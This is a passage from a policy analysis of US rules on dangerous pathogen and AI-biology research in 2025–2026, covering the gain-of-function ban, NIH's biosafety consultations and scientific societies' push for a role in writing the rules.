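ASM (2026) criticised the policy the day after its release. It called the definitions broad and the penalty for violations high, and it predicted that a ban on "swaths of research" would make the country less prepared for outbreaks. It also said the policy was ambiguous about the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research. The society offered to help the administration write a clearer process. It did not comment on the computational exemption.

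The other two associations were more restrained. In her article for FASEB, Cobb explained the rules and deadlines without criticising them and advised researchers to read the full text. COGR issued a summary of the new U.S. government policy in August. COGR made its strongest public objections in 2023, when it warned that assessing an unlimited range of pathogens would put an "untenable burden" on universities.

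ASM objected to broad definitions even though in 2023 it had supported judging research by its risk instead of by a list of agents, arguing that lists are static and encourage box-checking. COGR had preferred a list because it was clear. The administration chose the approach ASM favoured but attached a ban to it, which made vague wording more damaging. Under the 2023 proposals, an overly broad definition would have sent too many projects to review. Now a harmless project could lose its funding.

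The penalties make this worse. If a project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop work and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report this risks the five-year loss of funding. The federal panel may also audit up to a quarter of all declarations that a project is not dangerous. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* also identifies possible liability under the False Claims Act.

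In 2023, EBRC asked OSTP whether scientists would face consequences for failing to anticipate an effect. It warned that fear of liability might drive researchers away from useful work on pathogens. Under the 2026 policy, scientists do face consequences for such failures.

The complaint about preparedness is harder to assess. Officials wrote that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products, and they allowed a faster review during emergencies. But they did not repeat the 2024 list of vaccine and surveillance activities that usually needed no special review. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported that infectious disease and biosafety experts feared the restrictions could weaken the response to future outbreaks. Much will depend on how often the federal panel rejects proposals and how quickly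 it decides. In 2023 ASM recommended a 30-day limit for such reviews, a third of the time the panel normally has.

According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some people who wanted tighter rules feared that the vague wording would complicate the rules instead of clarifying them. The timetable is also inconsistent, since the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance in one place and 120 in another.

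### The case for the policy, and for stricter control

Bhattacharya defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Nextgov, he argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and that scientists, institutions and funders should answer for how they do so. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit government-wide prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. VOA, the government's broadcaster, made the administration's case in *U.S. Ends Gain of Function Research*, saying that scientific progress must never come at the expense of public safety.

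Inglesby and colleagues had made a more detailed argument for strict control in 2023. They pointed out that an escaped pandemic virus could harm people who never agreed to the risk and mostly did not know about it. They also doubted some of the claimed benefits. Researchers who recreated the 1918 influenza virus had credited the work with many advances in public health, but Inglesby and colleagues argued that none of these required the live virus, because all of them came from its genetic sequence or from existing knowledge.

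This argument supports restrictions on laboratories, but it is also a reason not to restrict computational research, since scientists could learn from sequences and models without making the virus. However, a model good enough to replace a dangerous experiment might also be useful to an attacker.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the policy on behalf of Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter control. He called it excellent that the ban covers creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. He also approved of reviewing uncertain cases individually, since no list could cover every possibility. He did not object to the computational exemption, and took the monitoring group as a sign that officials were paying attention to AI.

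### Where the exemption came from

The U.S. government appears to have issued the 2026 policy without first requesting public comments. Officials say on a government page that they developed it in response to the May 2025 order. The policy does not mention a comment period or NIH's listening sessions. The 2023 replies were still available, but OSTP had collected them for the Biden administration's revision.

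The exemption follows the reasoning COGR and EBRC gave in 2023, that officials should step in when somebody plans to make the organism. No official document seems to credit either body, though, and officials could easily have thought of the idea themselves. They also inherited a 2024 policy that already exempted computational work from compulsory oversight. The administration had its own reason to continue this, because biotechnology was a priority of its Genesis Mission. If the 2023 letters influenced the exemption, they probably did so through the 2024 policy.

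One small wording change is easier to connect with a submission. In 2023 OSTP proposed judging likely outcomes by what "an individual with scientific expertise" would expect. EBRC objected that experts often disagree and suggested referring to a majority of them. The 2026 policy refers to what, "generally, individuals with scientific expertise" would expect. Another commenter may have made the same point, but EBRC's request was specific and the text changed in that direction. Officials kept the phrase "non-trivial likelihood", which EBRC had called subjective and COGR had wanted to replace with something more measurable.

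Scientific bodies can still try to influence how agencies interpret such phrases. The policy directs agencies to "coordinate with relevant stakeholders" as they carry it out, but does not require them to publish draft guidance for comment. The Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP, must approve every agency's plan.

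## Requests for a standing role in writing the rules

Scientific bodies have often asked governments to involve them before publishing draft rules for comment, because by then the agency has usually settled the main questions, such as which research or models the rules will cover. The bodies differ considerably in the kind of involvement they want.

### Dialogue, risk assessment and panels

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has made the loosest request. In its July 2025 letter on AI, it asked NIH for a continuing dialogue. That September, in a letter titled *ASM Welcomes NIH Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, it offered to host NIH officials online or in person, including at its annual meeting, and NIH accepted. But an agency can satisfy a request for dialogue by sending somebody to a meeting, without showing anyone a draft or explaining its decisions.

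EBRC was more specific in December 2024, when AISI asked how to involve experts in assessing biological AI models. EBRC wanted outsiders to help identify the hazards, choose the methods and judge the results. Identifying hazards is probably the most important of these, because evaluators will not test for a danger nobody has identified. EBRC also suggested that chemists, biologists and AI researchers meet periodically to update a list of hazards and ways to reduce them.

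EBRC asked for periodic reports on whether the assessments had changed developers' safeguards. Almost every consultation on AI biosecurity lacks this evidence. However, the participants would be describing their own influence and might exaggerate it, and they would need developers to disclose what had changed.

Expert panels would have more power, because they would judge particular projects or models. EBRC proposed one for publicly funded biological models. In their 2024 reply to a congressional commission, four biosecurity bodies supported an independent group to assess AI models. Because a panel could delay or stop someone's work, who sits on it matters much more than who attends a meeting.

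### Are the reasons good?

One argument for involving scientists is that they know what happens in laboratories. Even Inglesby and colleagues, who wanted strict rules for risky pathogen research, wrote in 2023 that researchers and their institutions can tell earliest and most clearly whether a project is dangerous. They can also look for a safer way to do it. Federal officials may not know the details of an experiment, and ASM's complaint about suspended tuberculosis research suggests what can go wrong when they misjudge one.

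A society's knowledge of biology does not necessarily extend to AI. ASM told NIH that AI could not interpret biological information, which differed from what the National Academies committee had found. Biologists also disagree with one another. EBRC told AISI that opinions about the hazards of biological AI models were "still being formed", so a society may have no settled view to offer.

Another argument is that people follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. DNA screening offers some support for this. According to Epstein and colleagues, private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s and suppliers formed consortia to use it. The government issued its first guidance in 2010, and the industry turned it into its own standards. Suppliers faced no penalty for ignoring these standards, but by 2024, Hopkins reports, the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while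 smaller ones were inconsistent. Screening seems to have been most common among the companies that took part in developing the standards.

Inglesby and colleagues hoped that scientists would become more aware of the dangers by reviewing their own projects, as has happened with animal research. Life scientists now routinely try to use fewer animals and cause them less discomfort. But those scientists also face compulsory review, so the example does not show that participation alone is enough.

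Scientists also say they can spot rules that would block legitimate research. This is plausible, since vaccine researchers noticed the delays in getting access to AlphaFold 3. But there is little evidence on how many legitimate users AI safeguards turn away. EBRC asked for research on who uses biological models, how often, and which controls would keep some of them out. Until someone does that research, a society that warns its members will be blocked is partly guessing, and it has an interest in the outcome.

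Societies could collect some of the evidence themselves. The biosafety association ABSA International (2026) surveyed professionals in 2025 and 2026 before replying to NIH about the agency's biosafety rules. Officials would learn more from a similar survey of virologists who use AI tools than from a letter describing members' concerns.

Inglesby and colleagues answered the broader claim that oversight discourages science by arguing that the rules would cover only a tiny part of microbiology, and that scientists already accept restrictions for much less serious reasons than preventing a pandemic. They also warned that an accident might lead to unreasonable restrictions later. The 2026 ban gives this warning some support, since Nextgov reported that the ban came while some members of Congress were still blaming a laboratory for COVID-19.

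### How NIH involved people before writing a draft

NIH has come closest to giving scientists an early role. On 9 September 2025 it announced it would modernise its biosafety rules, which date from the early years of genetic engineering. The rules rely on institutional biosafety committees, local panels that review experiments at universities and other research institutions.

Between 30 September 2025 and 26 February 2026, NIH held six regional listening sessions. It also took comments online and met smaller groups. Four regional biosafety associations co-hosted the first session, a two-hour online meeting that was free and open to anyone who registered (NIH, *News & Announcements*). NIH (2025) posted a recording of it. According to MABioN, a network of biosafety professionals in the Midwest, people at that session commented on the structure of committees and on overlapping agencies. The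 third session lasted 75 minutes, and people had to register in advance to speak (MABioN, *third regional listening session to modernize and strengthen biosafety oversight*, 2026).

In the slides for the last session, NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), officials mainly asked who should be responsible for what, how local committees should work together, and when a committee could approve less strict physical containment without asking NIH. The slides don't mention AI.

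NIH asked for "individual input" throughout, probably because of the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Under the act, officials who want collective advice from an outside group generally have to give it a charter, balance its membership and open its meetings to the public. Officials can avoid these duties by collecting opinions from individuals. Societies that want a formal standing role would therefore have to accept more public scrutiny than they face at a listening session.

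### What microbiologists said, and what NIH wrote

ASM had three meetings with NIH about the new rules. At a webinar on 15 December 2025, members asked officials to match oversight to risk and avoid gaps between agencies (NIH, 2026). On 11 February, ASM biosafety specialists suggested sometimes letting institutions lower containment themselves, and giving local safety officers more power in place of some NIH approvals. They disagreed about whether biosafety committees should review non-medical plant research (NIH, 2026).

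The last meeting took place on 7 June 2026 at ASM's annual conference, as the society had suggested. According to NIH (2026), members said that oversight should match risk, that federal agencies should coordinate, and that federal, state and local oversight should fit together to reduce the burden.

None of the three summaries mentions AI. They are short and list only some of the comments, so a member may still have raised the subject. A year earlier, ASM had told NIH that funders should consider policies to stop AI from helping "bad actors", but it does not seem to have pushed for them at these meetings.

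NIH published the draft policy on 19 August in its *Request for Comment* (2026). Officials wrote that the feedback "has informed" the draft but did not say whose feedback. The draft bases oversight on risk, as ASM members wanted. However, NIH had itself put risk tiers on the agenda for the December webinar, so this does not show that the members influenced the draft.

The members may have had more influence on local control. NIH would let local committees lower containment for some moderate-risk experiments, but NIH would have to approve the first request for agents in the two highest risk groups. Both ideas appear on NIH's slides from 26 February, two weeks after the ASM specialists asked for more local power, though NIH may have had the options ready before that meeting.

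The draft does mention AI in its definition of a "novel agent or organism", which is something deliberately designed that does not exist in nature. One of NIH's examples is an organism made by synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence". If such an agent has no established containment level, the local committee must ask NIH to set one and cannot approve the work until NIH agrees. CITI Program (2026) places this research in the strictest of the draft's three levels of oversight. A team might therefore have to wait for federal approval before building an AI-designed virus, but the policy would not apply to a team that only designed one, because it covers laboratory research.

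People could comment on the draft until 19 October. NIH had planned to publish the final policy in the autumn, which left officials little time to deal with the comments.

### Joint work with NIST

NIST has worked with outsiders over longer periods through a consortium that its AI Safety Institute launched in February 2024. The consortium had more than 200 members, including companies, universities and non-profits, and they could contribute expertise directly, without waiting for a public consultation. The Center for Health Security pointed out to the institute that developers of biological models were largely missing. The consortium does not appear to have published any guidance on biology, so it is hard to tell what its members achieved.

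EBRC's collaboration with NIST was narrower and easier to trace. According to Hopkins, their joint work on safety tools for synthetic biology was announced on 16 February 2024. By December, EBRC had brought people together to agree on good practice in DNA screening and was starting to do the same internationally. It was also working on stress tests of screening systems, some using AI-designed sequences.

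This work probably helped prepare NIST for its later job of verifying screeners. But NIST chose its partner, and other societies do not appear to have had an equivalent opportunity.

OSTP's interagency group on AI and biology may now be the most relevant place for outside experts, but the July 2026 policy mentions no outside members.

### The April 2024 reply to the biotechnology commission

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to study how biotechnology would affect national defence. The commission published policy options on AI and biology in January 2024. Four bodies replied on 9 April: the Federation of American Scientists, the Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University.

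Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, supported the commission's idea of a consortium of government, industry and universities. They wanted it to include specialists in public health, law, economics and the social sciences as well as biosecurity and AI, and to balance the possible conflicts of interest of companies working in the field. In November 2023, the Center for Health Security held a meeting with AI companies, officials and biosecurity experts, where it saw a need for somewhere to share test results.

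They also wanted the commission to define the duties of its proposed risk-assessment group before anyone chose the members, so that the members would have the right experience. The group would assess most tools quickly and reserve detailed reviews for those that might help somebody make a pandemic pathogen.

Hopkins and colleagues doubted that controls at the point of publication would work, because by then a team has already passed dangerous information between colleagues and computers, often without much security. Journal publishers had also repeatedly asked the government to make such decisions earlier. This is a good practical reason for involving scientists at the start of a project, and it came from people who knew the history of disputes over pathogen research.

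The commission's final report followed on 8 April 2025.

| Request by the four bodies | What the commission had already proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Require all DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers | To consider how to make good screening practice official | Screening recommendations in the final report; bills still before Congress in late 2026 |
| Include a wide range of experts in a consortium and balance conflicts of interest | A consortium | Congress does not appear to have created it |
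| Define the duties of an independent risk-assessment group first | An independent group | Congress does not appear to have created it |
| Control access to new data that increase pandemic risk | Standardised biological data | Recommendations for shared data and standards; no access limits in the resulting bills |
| Require tests of highly capable AI models for pandemic risks | Not among its January options | No such requirement |

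Screening is the closest match, but the commission was already working on it and published its own paper on gene synthesis security in the same month as the reply. The four bodies mostly endorsed the commission's ideas and asked for stronger safeguards. The ideas about data survived, but the safeguard the bodies wanted to attach to them did not make it into legislation.

### A role in AI companies' own rules

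AI companies decide which biological questions their models refuse and which test results count as dangerous. No major developer appears to have given a scientific society a formal role in those decisions. Companies can hire individual biologists to test a model, and they meet biosecurity centres at events like the one in November 2023. But these biologists do not represent their profession, and companies can ignore their advice.

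Scientific societies have not pushed very hard for a standing role in writing the rules. ASM made its suggestion about refusing dangerous prompts to NIH, which does not control commercial chatbots. It could, for example, have asked the companies that run them to let microbiologists review a sample of refused requests and see how many came from ordinary research. That would draw on its members' knowledge, although the companies would have to protect users' privacy.

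### Scientists judging their own risks

Critics object that scientists who help write safety rules may be protecting their own research. In *Headwinds and harm*, the virologist Wain-Hobson calls "pushback from researchers" the one constant in the long dispute over dangerous pathogen research. In *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, he adds that institutional review boards did not stop American university laboratories from adapting bird flu viruses to humans. The ASM specialists' request for more local power would do little to reassure him.

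In 2023, Inglesby and colleagues also worried that OSTP might undervalue public safety because it had mainly asked how new rules would affect scientists and institutions. They asked officials to weigh public safety properly against researchers' concerns. People burdened by a rule have a strong reason to answer an RFI that the people it protects may never hear of.

They proposed that scientists identify risky projects and that the government assess them independently and without conflicts of interest. They also wanted officials to publish anonymized examples of past decisions, because the government released almost nothing about its reviews, so scientists could not learn from them.

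NIH's draft policy includes some similar protections. A biosafety committee would need at least five members, including two or more from outside the institution, and members could not help decide on projects in which they had a conflict of interest. The committee would have to post its minutes online. Members from the institution could still form a majority, and the outside members represent the local community, so they may not have the expertise to challenge a virologist.

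Wain-Hobson overgeneralises if he means that scientists always resist control. He complained that none of the three specialists in a July 2026 discussion of AI and bioweapons called for government intervention. But one of them, David Relman of Stanford University, had signed the 2023 reply in which Inglesby and colleagues preferred binding regulation of the riskiest pathogen research to voluntary guidance.

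The societies' influence also has limits. The government banned funding for some pathogen research in July 2026. ASM objected the next day that existing oversight ensured that trained professionals did such work under strict safety rules.

### A small circle, its funders and the companies

The same people often work on the documents in this field. Tom Inglesby signed the 2023 reply to OSTP, co-wrote the 2024 reply to the commission and co-wrote the 2026 proposal to restrict pathogen data. Melissa Hopkins worked on both replies, then helped write the Center for Health Security's comments to NIST in 2025 and an article on DNA screening in 2026. Agreement among these documents is therefore not independent confirmation that they are right.

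Some experts also move between government and the institutes that advise it. In RAND's 2026 podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, Steph Guerra describes working at OSTP and then building up NIST's ability to test AI models for national security risks before joining RAND. She can give officials unusually practical advice, but she may also share their assumptions about what the government should do.

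The best defence of relying on this small circle of advisers is that few people understand both pathogens and AI. Hopkins and colleagues told the commission in 2024 that there seemed to be a shortage of people able to test leading models for biological threats. They recommended university programmes combining the two subjects and more money for NIST. These measures would eventually give officials more advisers to choose from, but they would not help an agency writing rules this year.

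Funding can also link these bodies. Sentinel Bio, which pays for biosecurity work, endorsed the 2025 Geneva recommendations alongside the Center for Health Security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the expert meeting that the Federation of American Scientists summarised in 2026. A shared funder doesn't make an argument wrong, and the biosecurity bodies don't all agree. For example, EBRC thought controls on public data were probably not feasible, while researchers at the Center for Health Security proposed them.

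Officials could at least ask advisers to disclose their funding. NIH let people reply anonymously to its August 2026 consultation. This protects researchers who fear their employers or funders, but it means nobody can check whether several replies have the same backer.

Involving companies risks regulatory capture, a concern Hopkins raised about DNA screening. To keep strict rules from favouring large suppliers, she suggests clear public standards from NIST and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

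NIH also heard from commercial interests before it wrote its draft. It lists 18 smaller meetings up to April 2026, including sessions with Sabai, Advarra and WCG Clinical, which sell research review services. It also met people interested in biomanufacturing at an event arranged by Lewis-Burke Associates, which NIH (2026) describes as a government relations firm. NIH (2026) also published a summary of its one meeting with Biosafety Now, which campaigns for stricter oversight. The list includes no AI developer or biosecurity centre, so the people most likely to raise AI were largely absent.
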